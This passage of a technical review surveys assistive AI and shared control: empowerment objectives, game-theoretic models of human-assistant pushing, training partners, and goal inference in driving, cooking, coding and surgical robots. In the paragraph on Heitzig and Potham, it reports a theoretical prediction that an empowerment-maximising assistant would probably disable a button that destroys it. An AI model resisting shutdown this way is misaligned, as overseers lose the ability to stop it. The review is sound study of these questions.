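In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train the assistant on empowerment alone, which removes the weight. They also calculate empowerment from the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible choice of actions. Their measure, *effective empowerment*, is how much knowing the person's current action helps predict the state at a random later moment, given how the person and the assistant act.

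To estimate it, they train networks to judge how likely each later state is, once with the person's action and once without it. The assistant's reward is

log [P(x′ | x, a, h) / P(x′ | x, a)]

The assistant gets a reward of 2 bits if steering left makes a later position four times as likely as it would otherwise be, and no reward if the driver's steering makes no difference.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon,

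√(effective empowerment) ≤ (β/e) × (the person's average return)

where β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions. Increasing empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the return. The average, however, covers every goal the person might have, and the proof assumes that these goals are spread evenly over all states. In a race, that would make a driver as likely to want the gravel trap as the finish line. The guarantee could also hold on average while one particular driver did worse.

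They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game in which the assistant passes ingredients and dishes to a simulated cook trained by imitation. The figures are average rewards:

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

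The most useful comparison is with the random assistant, which matched or beat both older methods almost everywhere. Effective empowerment beat it in all three kitchens, though by only 2.4 points in the ring. In the ring, the effective empowerment assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in an empty pot and then add another, even though a second pot was nearly full. This is fairly pure deference, because the assistant followed the cook's lead even when doing so was somewhat less efficient. No real people took part in these experiments.

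Using actual behaviour to measure empowerment creates a problem with decisive people. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that someone who pursues a known goal with no randomness generates no information of this kind. If an expert always brakes at the same point, the braking reveals nothing beyond what the car's position already did. Effective empowerment is then zero whether the assistant respects the braking or overrides it.

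### Writing the predictable part and stopping

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to assistants that suggest code. A programmer typing boilerplate has little empowerment, because the next line is easy to predict. The assistant should write the boilerplate and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

For training, they cut a finished program at a random point and ask a language model how probable the rest of it is. They keep the longest continuation for which

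−log₂ P(continuation) < η

and train the assistant to produce it. With η = 0.32, the whole continuation must have a probability of at least 80%. Three pieces of text with probabilities of 0.95 pass, at 86% together. If the next piece is an even choice between two designs, the total falls to 43% and the example stops before it.

A choice can't carry more information about the future than its own unpredictability, so unpredictability sets an upper bound on empowerment. Predictable text must therefore have low empowerment, but unpredictable text can have low empowerment too. For example, a variable's name may be hard to predict and make no difference to the program.

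A language model simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems. With one small assistant model, the pair solved 17.6% of them after empowerment training and 7.0% with the best alternative. With a different simulated programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. In that second test, an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (short chunks of text) had 54% of its suggestions accepted, compared with 32% for the empowerment-trained assistant, but the pair solved only 15.6% of the problems.

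Eighteen people then tried two assistants without knowing which was which. The alternative was an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion:

| | Empowerment | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Average length, in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

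People clearly liked the more restrained assistant. They accepted a larger share of its suggestions, but that works out to only about 17 accepted suggestions per person, compared with 21 for the alternative. The comparison doesn't show whether these results came from good stopping points or from fewer and shorter interruptions, and it doesn't measure whether people solved more problems.

In this method, η plays a similar role to a weight on a task reward, which the method lacks. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues used η = 4 with people, which lowers the required probability from 80% to about 6%. A training example could then continue past three 50/50 choices, so an assistant at this setting doesn't leave every decision to the programmer.

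### Power over things nobody wants

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that maximising empowerment can leave a person unable to achieve any of their goals. In one example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. One assistant blocks all four goals but gives the person a board of seven switches. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The other assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal, which allows only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore chooses the switchboard.

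Empowerment also stays the same if someone swaps left and right on the steering wheel, because the driver's actions still determine where the car goes, even though it no longer goes where the driver intends.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, respond by counting goals instead of outcomes. For each goal g on a list, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would achieve it if they tried, with later success counting for less. The person's power is

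log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where ζ is above 1, and they suggest 2. Leaving out the discount for delay, four rooms that the person can certainly reach are still worth 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, the four rooms are worth log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, less than two reliable ones. Swapping left and right now lowers the score, because a driver who tries to reach a goal misses it.

The switchboard loses its advantage only if the list of goals omits the switch settings. Designers therefore still have to decide what people might plausibly want, as they did for Dream2Assist, but the assistant no longer has to guess which of those goals a person has.

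### Keeping options open against the person's wishes

Some goals involve giving up options. Myers and colleagues mention a family that decides to have a child. The family will have fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not hinder the decision for that reason. On a race track, a driver close behind a rival can either pass or stay back. Once the driver passes, that choice is gone, so an assistant rewarded for keeping options open may prefer to keep the driver undecided.

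One reply is that the assistant should look further ahead. Passing the rival may open up more of the track, and a gate at the top of the stairs prevents injuries that would restrict people far more than the gate does. But an assistant can account for the gate's benefit only if it predicts falls, so it needs a model of human error. Some defenders of empowerment also concede that it approximates only people's long-term interests, and they would have the assistant learn short-term wishes separately. Almost everything a driver wants in a race lasting minutes is short-term, so the assistant would have to learn most of it that way.

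Heitzig and Potham's measure gives the assistant a reason to obey eventually, since a person whose orders never take effect cannot achieve the goals behind them. In their example, where a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time, the assistant asks for one confirmation before carrying out an irreversible action. Their analysis also predicts less welcome behaviour. The assistant would usually let people pause it, but would probably disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose the power its help gives them. These results come from small theoretical models, without experiments.

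Power also differs from wellbeing, since a choice of four rooms is worth 2 bits whether the rooms are comfortable or dangerous. Defenders can answer that the person will judge the rooms, which works if the person judges well and has time to look. Heitzig and Potham expect an assistant that maximises the original measure to offer as many options as possible, and expect theirs to stop adding options once people begin to choose badly among them. Rewarding satisfaction has a different problem. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, warns that optimising for short-term satisfaction may undermine people's long-term empowerment.

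An assistant that increases one person's power can reduce another's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants to help one simulated person on a grid that a bystander also used. Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities. Assistants that inferred the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%, most often when they could freeze the bystander in place. Yang and colleagues then rewarded the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Across 106 layouts where the bystander had lost power, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward. The researchers weighted the two people equally and know of no objective way to choose the weights.

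## Do the weights still work when the human reacts to the assistant?

Designers usually set the weight on an intervention penalty while training the assistant with a simulated human whose habits never change. Dream2Assist learned with frozen drivers, and Tan and colleagues tuned their penalties on simulated pilots. A frozen driver reacts to the car's position, but always in the same way. Real drivers also learn what the assistant tends to do. They may steer less once it helps them and harder once it resists them, and both reactions change the effect of a given weight.

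### Two players pushing on one wheel

A small game shows the effect. The human pushes with u_H and the assistant with u_A, and the car receives the sum. Each player has a goal, g, for that sum and a cost of effort, r, and tries to minimise

(u_H + u_A − g_i)² + r_i u_i²

where i is H or A. For the assistant, r is the weight of a squared intervention penalty. Each player's best reply to the other is

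u_i = (g_i − the other player's push) / (1 + r_i)

Suppose the human and the assistant both want a total of 1, and both effort costs are 1. A human alone would push 0.5, because getting closer to 1 would not be worth the extra effort. The assistant's best reply to 0.5 is 0.25. The human's push then drops to 0.375, the assistant's push rises to 0.3125, and the adjustments shrink until each pushes about 0.33. Neither can do better by changing alone, which makes this a *Nash equilibrium*.

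| Assistant's goal (human's is 1) | Assistant's effort cost | Human's push | Assistant's push | Total | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 0.50 | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 |

When the human and assistant have opposed goals and equal costs, both push hard and cancel each other out. Raising the assistant's cost to 4 shifts the outcome towards the human's goal, but the human would still do better with no assistant. When they share a goal, the higher cost leaves the human doing more of the work and ending up further from that goal.

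The alignment term in the semi-cooperative reward changes the assistant's goal but not its effort cost. If the assistant infers the goal correctly, the human is best off with the stronger assistant. If it sometimes infers the opposite goal, the weaker assistant is better for the human on average once the error rate passes about 13%, and above about 21%, having no assistant is better than having either.

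Suppose the designer had trained the assistant with a recording of the human acting alone, always pushing 0.5. With a shared goal, the designer would expect totals of 0.75 at an effort weight of 1 and 0.60 at a weight of 4, but the totals with a human who reacts are 0.67 and 0.56. With opposed goals, the designer would expect −0.25 and 0.20, but the totals are 0 and 0.33. Raising the weight from 1 to 4 still moves the total in the expected direction, but only about three-quarters as far.

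Dream2Assist penalizes the size of the intervention instead of its square, which makes the human's reaction matter more. If the assistant has the same goal as the human and a penalty of λ|u_A| with λ = 0.2, it pushes until the total is 0.1 short of the goal, at 0.9. The recorded human supplies 0.5 of that, so the assistant supplies 0.4. A real person would relax as the assistant helped, and the assistant would make up the difference, until the human supplied 0.1 and the assistant 0.8. For any λ below 1, the assistant intervenes exactly twice as much with the reacting human as with the recording, so an assistant whose penalty was tuned on the recording would look far more restrained in training than in use.

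This depends on the human disliking effort. Someone who enjoys driving may not ease off at all, and turning a light steering wheel takes little effort. In physical therapy, though, the reaction is well known. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* describes "slacking", an automatic, slow reduction in effort when a robot keeps the patient's error small. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* defines it as reduced effort when the robot assists more than the task requires. In the game, slacking is the human's best reply.

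A designer can also weaken the assistant in only some respects. *Non-Normalized Shared-Constraint Dynamic Games for Human–Robot Collaboration with Asymmetric Responsibility* (2025) has the human and the robot share a safety constraint but attach different weights to it, so that one takes more responsibility for meeting it. An assistant designed this way could intervene weakly in overtaking but still act strongly to avoid walls.

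### Games that run continuously

Engineers have studied the continuous version of this problem for years, mostly for robots that share a handle or steering wheel with a person. In a *differential game*, equations of motion describe how the two players' forces move the machine, and each player minimises a penalty added up over time.

Musić and Hirche (2020), in *Haptic Shared Control for Human-Robot Collaboration*, assume that the human minimises tracking error plus their own squared effort. The robot minimises tracking error plus its own squared effort and the human's. The last term makes the robot an assistant. In the one-step game this term would change nothing, because the robot cannot alter a push that the human is making at the same moment. Over time it matters, because any error the robot removes now is error that the human doesn't have to work on later.

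The standard way to solve such a game requires both players' cost functions. Musić and Hirche relax this requirement by assuming only the form of the human's cost function and estimating the human's control gains, or how strongly the person responds to a given error, during the task. The robot predicts the motion from its current estimate, compares the prediction with what happened, and adjusts the estimate. In simulation, the estimates reached the true values, which requires a path varied enough to reveal them. With a person holding the device, tracking improved and the robot's gains settled. Musić and Hirche take this as a sign that the players reached an equilibrium, but steady gains show only that the estimates stopped changing. The human and the robot both knew the path, so the experiment doesn't cover disagreement about the goal.

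*Differential game theory for versatile physical human–robot interaction* (Li, Carboni and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier robot that estimates the user's control strategy and responds optimally. In a commentary on it, Drnach and Ting (2019) point out that the robot helped more when a user was too weak for a reaching task and became competitive as the user improved. That may be useful in training, but a driver who wanted help would be unlikely to welcome an assistant that began to oppose them as they got better.

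Estimating the human's cost function is hard if it changes when the assistant is switched on. Inga, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, tested this with 42 people, who used a steering wheel to follow a moving line with and without assistance, for four minutes each, in random order. The assistance was the same for everyone, ignored the driver's input, and was too weak to follow the line by itself. From about 15 seconds of each run, they estimated how heavily each person seemed to weigh tracking error against effort. The weights differed significantly between the two conditions. For the one participant whose runs they show in full, the wheel moved similarly with and without assistance but the torque differed, and the weights from the solo run could not explain the torque with assistance.

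The difference might not reflect what people wanted, because the method assumes they know the assistant's torque in advance. Someone who misjudged the coming help could therefore appear to have a different cost function. Either way, a designer may not be able to use data from people driving alone, such as the 48 drivers in the Dream2Assist study, to predict how hard the same people will steer with an assistant.

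The engineer needs the human's cost function to design the assistant's, but the human's cost function depends on the assistant, which doesn't exist yet. Varga (2024) calls this a causality dilemma in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*. A natural response is to keep estimating the human's cost function while the two work together. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026) does this for people who choose less than optimally. Most such games still give both players much the same aim. In *Shared Autonomy*, Banik and Hovakimyan extend a related game, in which the human and AI take turns in control, to the semi-cooperative case, where their aims partly diverge. The results so far are preliminary.

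### Weakening the assistant with real people

People seem to adjust to a machine roughly as these games predict. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023), participants and an adaptive machine each had a quadratic cost, like the players above. The experimenters chose the costs so that each player's optimum and the equilibria were at different points, and play converged to the equilibria. However, the experimenters prescribed the human's cost, while a driver already has their own.

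Hafs, Farr and colleagues (2026), in *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, had a robot predict the user's control over the short period that people plan ahead. Interaction stayed stable for all participants and took less human effort. People adapted to the robot, and adjusting a single assistance parameter changed how they behaved. This suggests a weight could still set the balance, although the parameter shapes the human's behaviour as well as the robot's.

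The most direct test of a weakened assistant comes from Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*. Their participants held a pen-like device that could push back, and followed a moving point in three dimensions. At each step, the device's cost is

tracking error + its own effort + τ × (its force − α × the person's command)²

where tracking error and effort are also squared. At τ = 0, this is an ordinary two-player game. As τ grows, the device corrects less and moves closer to adding a scaled copy of the person's command, much like power steering. Twelve people spent 60 seconds with each of eight settings, in varying order:

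| Setting | Average error (mm) | Work done against the person (joules) | Workload (0–100) | Sense of agency (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional guidance | about 9 | 0.053 | 44.0 | 2.05 |
| τ = 0 | about 9 | 0.040 | 43.9 | 2.68 |
| τ = 1 | about 9 | 0.020 | 32.5 | 3.68 |
| τ = 2 | about 9 | 0.012 | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| τ = 3 | about 9 | 0.017 | 35.4 | 5.28 |
| τ = 5 | about 11 | at most 0.014 | 44.7 | 5.66 |
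| τ = 8 | about 14 | at most 0.014 | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| No assistance | about 15 | 0 | 65.0 | 6.37 |

The person and the device had the same target, so the simple game predicts that weakening the device can only add to the person's work. The results fit this prediction from τ = 2 upwards, with workload more than doubling by τ = 8. Between τ = 0 and τ = 2, however, weakening the device made the task easier without reducing accuracy. This is probably because people's moment-to-moment movements toward the target differed from the device's, so a strong device opposed some of them.

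τ makes corrections smaller, as an intervention penalty does, and also pulls the device towards whatever the person is doing, so the experiment can't separate these two possible causes. This combination is closer to the full semi-cooperative reward than a penalty alone would be, except that the device follows the person's present command and infers no objective. A version with α = 0 would have isolated the penalty. The formula also takes the person's command at each step as given, so the theory doesn't predict how people adapt, and a minute per setting gave them little time to adapt.

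### A surgical robot trained with the wrong partner

Designers choose a training partner for the assistant, as well as the weights, before a real person uses it. In *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026) studied what happens when the assistant's habits depend on the choice of partner.

In the simulation, a human and an assistant apply forces to the same surgical instrument, and the forces add up. The instrument has to follow a straight path, go around an obstacle and return to the path within 20 seconds. Each side is rewarded for progress and safety and penalized for both its own force and its partner's. Both sides then receive the average of the two rewards, so the game is fully cooperative. If the force weights are the same for both sides, a unit of force reduces the team's reward by the same amount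 whoever applies it, and forces that cancel each other reduce the reward without moving the instrument.

Zhang, Handwerker and Varga trained some assistants with a fixed partner, a program that behaves like a damped spring and pulls the instrument towards a point slightly further along the straight path. They trained the others with a learned partner, a second network that started untrained and improved alongside the assistant. They used three training methods with each kind of partner. MADDPG and rMAPPO handle safety through penalties in the reward, while the epigraph method treats safety as a separate constraint.

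They then froze the six assistants and replaced the training partner with two real operators, who moved the instrument with a stylus. Each operator completed five runs with each assistant, 60 in all:

| Training method | Training partner | Successful runs | Average steps | Time with opposing forces | Force cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 551 | 59% | 31% |
| MADDPG | Learned | 9 of 10 | 787 | 90% | 74% |
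| rMAPPO | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 625 | 69% | 42% |
| rMAPPO | Learned | 7 of 10 | 899 | 99.7% | 86% |
| Epigraph | Fixed | 10 of 10 | 543 | 26% | 18% |
| Epigraph | Learned | 10 of 10 | 668 | 94% | 54% |

With every method, the assistant that had trained with a learned partner was slower and opposed the operator more, so a shared reward evidently did not prevent conflict. In simulation, too, the partners in both penalty-trained pairs often pushed in opposite directions. Some of the assistant's opposition may therefore be behavior that worked well enough in training because its partner had adapted to it.

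Touching the obstacle did not end a run, so successful runs were not always safe. The MADDPG and rMAPPO assistants trained with the fixed partner spent about 2% of their time with the operators in contact with the obstacle, while neither epigraph assistant touched it.

These results come from only two people and one trained assistant for each row of the table. The researchers had also used the same two people's movements to calibrate the stylus. The stylus could not measure the operators' forces, so the researchers estimated them from how far the instrument lagged behind the hand. When an assistant holds the instrument back, the operator will therefore appear to be pushing harder.

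Zhang, Handwerker and Varga did not test an unequal reward that penalizes the assistant more for its force than the human, so their study does not show whether weakening the assistant would have helped. It might have reduced the wasted force. But the fixed partner never planned a detour, so the assistant was responsible for going round the obstacle during training, and it might have done this less reliably if it had been penalized more for pushing.

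### Training with many different partners

Two networks that learn together can develop conventions that other partners don't follow. The usual remedy is to train the assistant with many partners, as Dream2Assist did using fictitious co-play. The surgical study used one partner at a time, so it doesn't test this remedy. Most of the evidence with real people comes from the cooking game Overcooked, where methods have improved quickly.

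Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for the partners with the largest *regret*, which is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the assistant. A partner who scores 100 with a copy and 40 with the assistant has a regret of 60, while one who never moves scores zero with both and has a regret of zero. Simply looking for low scores would find saboteurs, or partners who stand in a corner. The search can also choose only among partners produced by a network that learned from cooperative play and no longer changes.

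Forty people played with this assistant and five others. In the harder of two kitchens, teams with the new assistant scored 38% more than teams with the previous best assistant. In the other kitchen, the difference was not significant, perhaps because both assistants were close to the maximum score.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. It uses fictitious co-play, but trains both the partners and the assistant across many computer-generated layouts. The assistant also learns to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner. In a simpler foraging game, an assistant trained in varied places but only with itself earned about half as much with new partners in new places.

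In Overcooked, 73 people played with six assistants in two kitchens. Teams scored highest with the assistant that had trained on both kinds of variety, although it had never encountered either kitchen and four of the other five assistants had trained in them. Participants also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

Higher scores don't necessarily mean that an assistant responds to its partner. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, recruited 36 people, five of them for a pilot, to play with assistants from four earlier methods that use varied partners. They counted how often a player did something the other could build on, such as putting an onion on the counter between them, and how often the other player built on it. In a kitchen where either player could make soup alone, the assistants did not build on 70% to 98% of such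 actions by the humans, and fictitious co-play did worst. In a kitchen where neither player could finish a soup alone, the range was 37% to 41%.

A player who puts an onion on a counter may not intend the other player to use it, so these figures probably overstate how often the assistants ignored their partners. The difference between the kitchens is more informative. Where cooperation was optional, a team's score correlated only weakly with how much the players built on each other's actions (0.19, against 0.81 where cooperation was necessary). An assistant can therefore score well while its partner works around it. Biswas and colleagues added a reward for actions that the other player went on to use. This increased cooperation during training without lowering scores, but they have not reported testing the retrained assistants with people.

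These results apply only partly to shared control. As in the Minecraft study, the two players control separate bodies instead of sharing one steering wheel. They also share the whole reward and face no penalty for intervening, so the studies offer little guidance on how to set one. In shared control itself, the choice of training partner determined whether Sha and colleagues' assistant was useful at all. Training with varied partners may help if some of them resemble real users, but adding more unrealistic partners may not.

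The studies with people were also short. Participants played one brief game at a time with each assistant. This tests whether an assistant can cope with differences between people, but not with one person who gradually steers less because help has always come. A large set of frozen drivers would not include that person either, so designers could add simulated drivers who relax when helped and push back when opposed, at different speeds and to different degrees. The learned partner in the surgical study did adapt during training, but only to a single assistant, and the assistants trained that way opposed the real operators most.

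## How sure must the assistant be of what the human wants?

If the assistant infers the wrong objective, the alignment term rewards it for working against the driver. Dream2Assist almost always inferred the right objective for the simulated drivers it had trained with, but real drivers' objectives will be harder to infer. The accuracy an assistant needs also depends on how well the driver does without help.

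### Where help starts to pay

In the one-step rule with λ = 0.2, the assistant moves the steering only to within 0.1 of its target. Suppose the driver might pass on either side, so the target could be +0.5 or −0.5, and this driver wants +0.5.

A novice steers 0. If the assistant infers the correct target, it adds 0.4 and the squared error is (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01. If it infers the other one, it subtracts 0.4 and the squared error is (0.5 + 0.4)² = 0.81. Without help, the error is 0.5² = 0.25. If the inference is correct with probability p, help reduces the average error when

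0.01p + 0.81(1 − p) < 0.25

which means that p must exceed 0.56/0.80, or 70%.

If a skilled driver already steers 0.3, the car still ends up at 0.4 or −0.4. But the error without help is only 0.2² = 0.04, so p must exceed 0.77/0.80, or about 96%.

| Driver | Error without help | Error, correct inference | Error, wrong inference | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, steers 0 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 70% |
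| Skilled, steers 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 96% |

An assistant that is right 80% of the time cuts the novice's average error from 0.25 to 0.17, but raises the skilled driver's from 0.04 to 0.17. No single penalty weight suits both. At 80% accuracy, the novice does best with λ = 0.4. Because the penalty suppresses small corrections first, an assistant with that weight never makes the small correction that would help the skilled driver, but still makes a large one whenever it infers the wrong target. Preventing the large one takes λ = 1.6, but the novice gets no help once λ reaches 1.

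The exact percentages depend on the distance between the targets and on squaring the errors. After a change of objective, Dream2Assist took 4 to 8 seconds to regain 90% accuracy. That accuracy would be enough for this novice but not for this skilled driver.

### Helping less when less sure

An assistant can also reduce its help when it is unsure. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) take a weighted average of the human's and the assistant's commands, and the assistant's weight, s, rises with its confidence in the predicted goal. In the example above, an assistant that steers straight for its inferred target with s = 1 must be right more than 75% of the time to help the novice and more than 96% to help the skilled driver. As s approaches zero, those thresholds fall to 50% and 80%, so gentle help is worth giving on weaker evidence.

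To predict the goal, they measure how far out of the way the person has gone. If every goal is equally likely at the start,

P(goal | path) ∝ exp(−(cost so far + least cost from here − least cost from the start))

Suppose a person has moved a robot's hand 3 units. Object A was 5 units away at the start and is now 4 units away, so reaching it this way takes 2 units more than going straight there. Object B was 7.5 units away and is now 5, so reaching it takes only 0.5 units more. B is therefore e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely to be the person's goal, even though A is closer.

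The assistant calculates its confidence separately from its prediction of the goal. One proposed measure is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. This is easy to compute, but it measures only how near the predicted goal is, so confidence can be high when the robot is close to the wrong object.

Eight people tested the blending by moving their own bodies to steer a robot arm towards one of two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa controlled whether the robot's prediction was right, and compared two ways of setting the weight. The timid version never took full control, while the aggressive one took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Tasks averaged about 28 seconds, and wrong predictions added 30. The aggressive version was faster on hard tasks when the prediction was right, but slower whenever it was wrong. Dragan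 and Srinivasa estimated that it would be faster overall only if the robot was wrong less than 16% of the time. The required accuracy of 84% lies between the two break-even points calculated above, but it comes from only eight people and compares two levels of help rather than help with no help.

*A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) concludes that the weight on the robot's action should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even on the individual. The break-even calculation supports all of this. A designer using the semi-cooperative reward could follow this advice by raising the intervention penalty when the driver is skilled or the assistant is unsure what the driver wants.

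### Helping with what the likely goals share

Confidence-based blending holds back even when every plausible goal calls for the same action. If a cup and a bottle are side by side at the far end of a table, the robot's hand has to move forward either way. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, have the assistant choose the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals:

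Q(action) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(action)

Here b(g) is the assistant's current belief in goal g, and Q_g is the cost of taking the action now and then acting optimally for g. The calculation is done as if the assistant will learn the true goal at the next step, which makes it fast enough for live control. As a result, the assistant also never acts just to find out what the person wants, so it won't push against someone to test their reaction.

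The robot's cost is the user's own cost plus the squared difference between the robot's action and the user's command. This is close to the semi-cooperative reward with a squared intervention penalty, except that it averages over the goals instead of committing to one.

The result depends on the shape of the cost function. If the cost is the squared error and the assistant considers +0.5 and −0.5 equally likely, the best compromise is 0, so it would pull the skilled driver back from 0.3 towards the middle. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by using a cost that is constant per step until the hand is close to a target. Halfway between two goals, moving towards one reduces its cost by as much as it increases the other's, so the assistant leaves the choice to the user. As one goal becomes more likely, the assistant helps proportionally more.

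Ten people who had robotics experience but were new to the system used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a glass. They were significantly faster and gave significantly less input with this method than with confidence-based blending, but on average they slightly preferred the blending.

One participant's trials suggest that a person may oppose the assistant even when it knows their goal. Javdani and colleagues recalculated what the assistant would have done if it had known the true goal from the start, and the participant's commands still sometimes opposed those actions. The assistant would have moved towards the correct object in a way this person didn't want, because its model of how to reach the object was wrong.

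### When the real objective is not on the list

Both methods assign probabilities only to known goals. If the human's real goal is not among them, the probabilities still add up to one, so the assistant can become very confident in whichever wrong goal best fits the human's behavior.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have the robot estimate two things at once: the objective, θ, and how well any objective explains what the person does. Their model of the person is

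P(input | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the input under θ)

A person acts almost perfectly for θ when β is high and at random when β = 0. Most methods fix β in advance. If the robot estimates β instead, a low value under every θ is a warning that the real objective may be missing from the candidates.

A simplified version with the two steering targets shows what this can and cannot detect. The cost is the squared distance from the target, and each driver steers twice. The table gives the β that best fits the more likely target, and then uses it to calculate the belief in +0.5, starting from even odds:

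| What the driver wants | Two commands | Best-fitting β | Belief in +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, steady hand | 0.45, 0.55 | 200 | almost 100% |
| +0.5, clumsy | 0, 1 | 2 | 98% |
| 0, not on the list | 0, 0 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.2, not on the list | 0.2, 0.2 | 5.6 | 99% |

The third driver is easy to spot because β is low and neither target gains support. The fourth looks like a somewhat clumsy driver aiming for +0.5. With λ = 0.2, the assistant would add 0.2 and move the car away from where this driver wanted it. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, especially when it has many objectives to choose from. Telling the two apart requires more varied input from the person.

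They demonstrate the method on a robot arm carrying a cup. In one example, the robot's possible objectives covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but a simulated demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body. The robot's belief settled on the lowest values of β and spread almost evenly over all its possible objectives.

Corrections during a task need a faster calculation. The robot compares the person's push, h, with the smallest push, h*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

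β = constant / (‖h‖² − ‖h*‖²)

Someone who wants the cup nearer the table pushes straight down, which is efficient, so β is high. Someone who turns the cup upright and happens to lower it uses much more force than lowering it requires, so β is low and the robot learns less from the correction. When a person tried to keep the cup upright, a robot with fixed β wrongly changed the weight it gave to being near the table, and its motion began to oscillate. The robot that estimated β avoided most of this mistake but still did not learn to keep the cup upright.

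When the robot's confidence is low, the right response depends on whose task it is. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could stop and ask, or disregard the correction and carry on with its task. In a shared car, disregarding the driver would be the opposite of deference. A better response is to give the driver full control, much as Milli and colleagues' assistant keeps obeying when the first orders it receives suggest that its model is incomplete.

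### Combining a command with a pretrained policy

Newer systems replace the designer's list of goals with large amounts of recorded behaviour. In *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026), for example, the user says what they want, and a pretrained vision-language-action model carries out the broad movements alone. The model is a network that turns camera images and transcribed spoken instructions into robot motions. The user joins in when the robot is about to grasp or release something, or at any other time by moving a joystick.

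While both are in control, Assistron combines them by Bayes' rule:

P(action | command) ∝ P(command | action) × P(action)

P(action) is how likely the pretrained model is to produce the action without the user's command. P(command | action) is a bell curve centered on the action, and its width represents how imprecise the command is. The narrower the curve, the more closely the robot follows the joystick and the less it relies on the model. Song and colleagues use an approximation to apply the rule while the model is still generating its motion, without retraining the model.

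Bayes' rule can work much better than averaging when the model predicts several possible actions. Suppose the model gives equal probability to actions near +0.5 and −0.5, with a spread of 0.1 around each, and the user commands 0.2 with an assumed spread of 0.3. Averaging the command equally with a proposal of −0.5 gives −0.15, which is in the wrong direction. Bayes' rule gives an 88% chance of an action near +0.5, centred on 0.47. But a user who really wants 0.2 is no better served than before, because the model gives 0.2 a very low probability.

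Seventeen novices used the robot to open a drawer and put four objects in their places, within seven minutes:

| Control | Share of the five subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model with voice commands | 13.7% | ran out of time |
| Joystick alone | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |

Participants were slightly less successful with Assistron than with the joystick, but gave input only 56.5% of the time, or about 183 seconds. In a separate test on one task, combining the commands by Bayes' rule produced significantly shorter movements than averaging them or using the joystick alone.

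Stating the goal did not remove every misunderstanding. In one run, the user had just opened the drawer and told the robot to put the grape inside, but the robot stayed at the drawer until the user pulled it away. Participants also rated Assistron lower than the joystick for trust and for doing what they wanted. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the user's corrections are among the actions the model might produce. They suggest detecting when this assumption fails and switching to manual control, which would bring their method close to Bobu and colleagues' approach.

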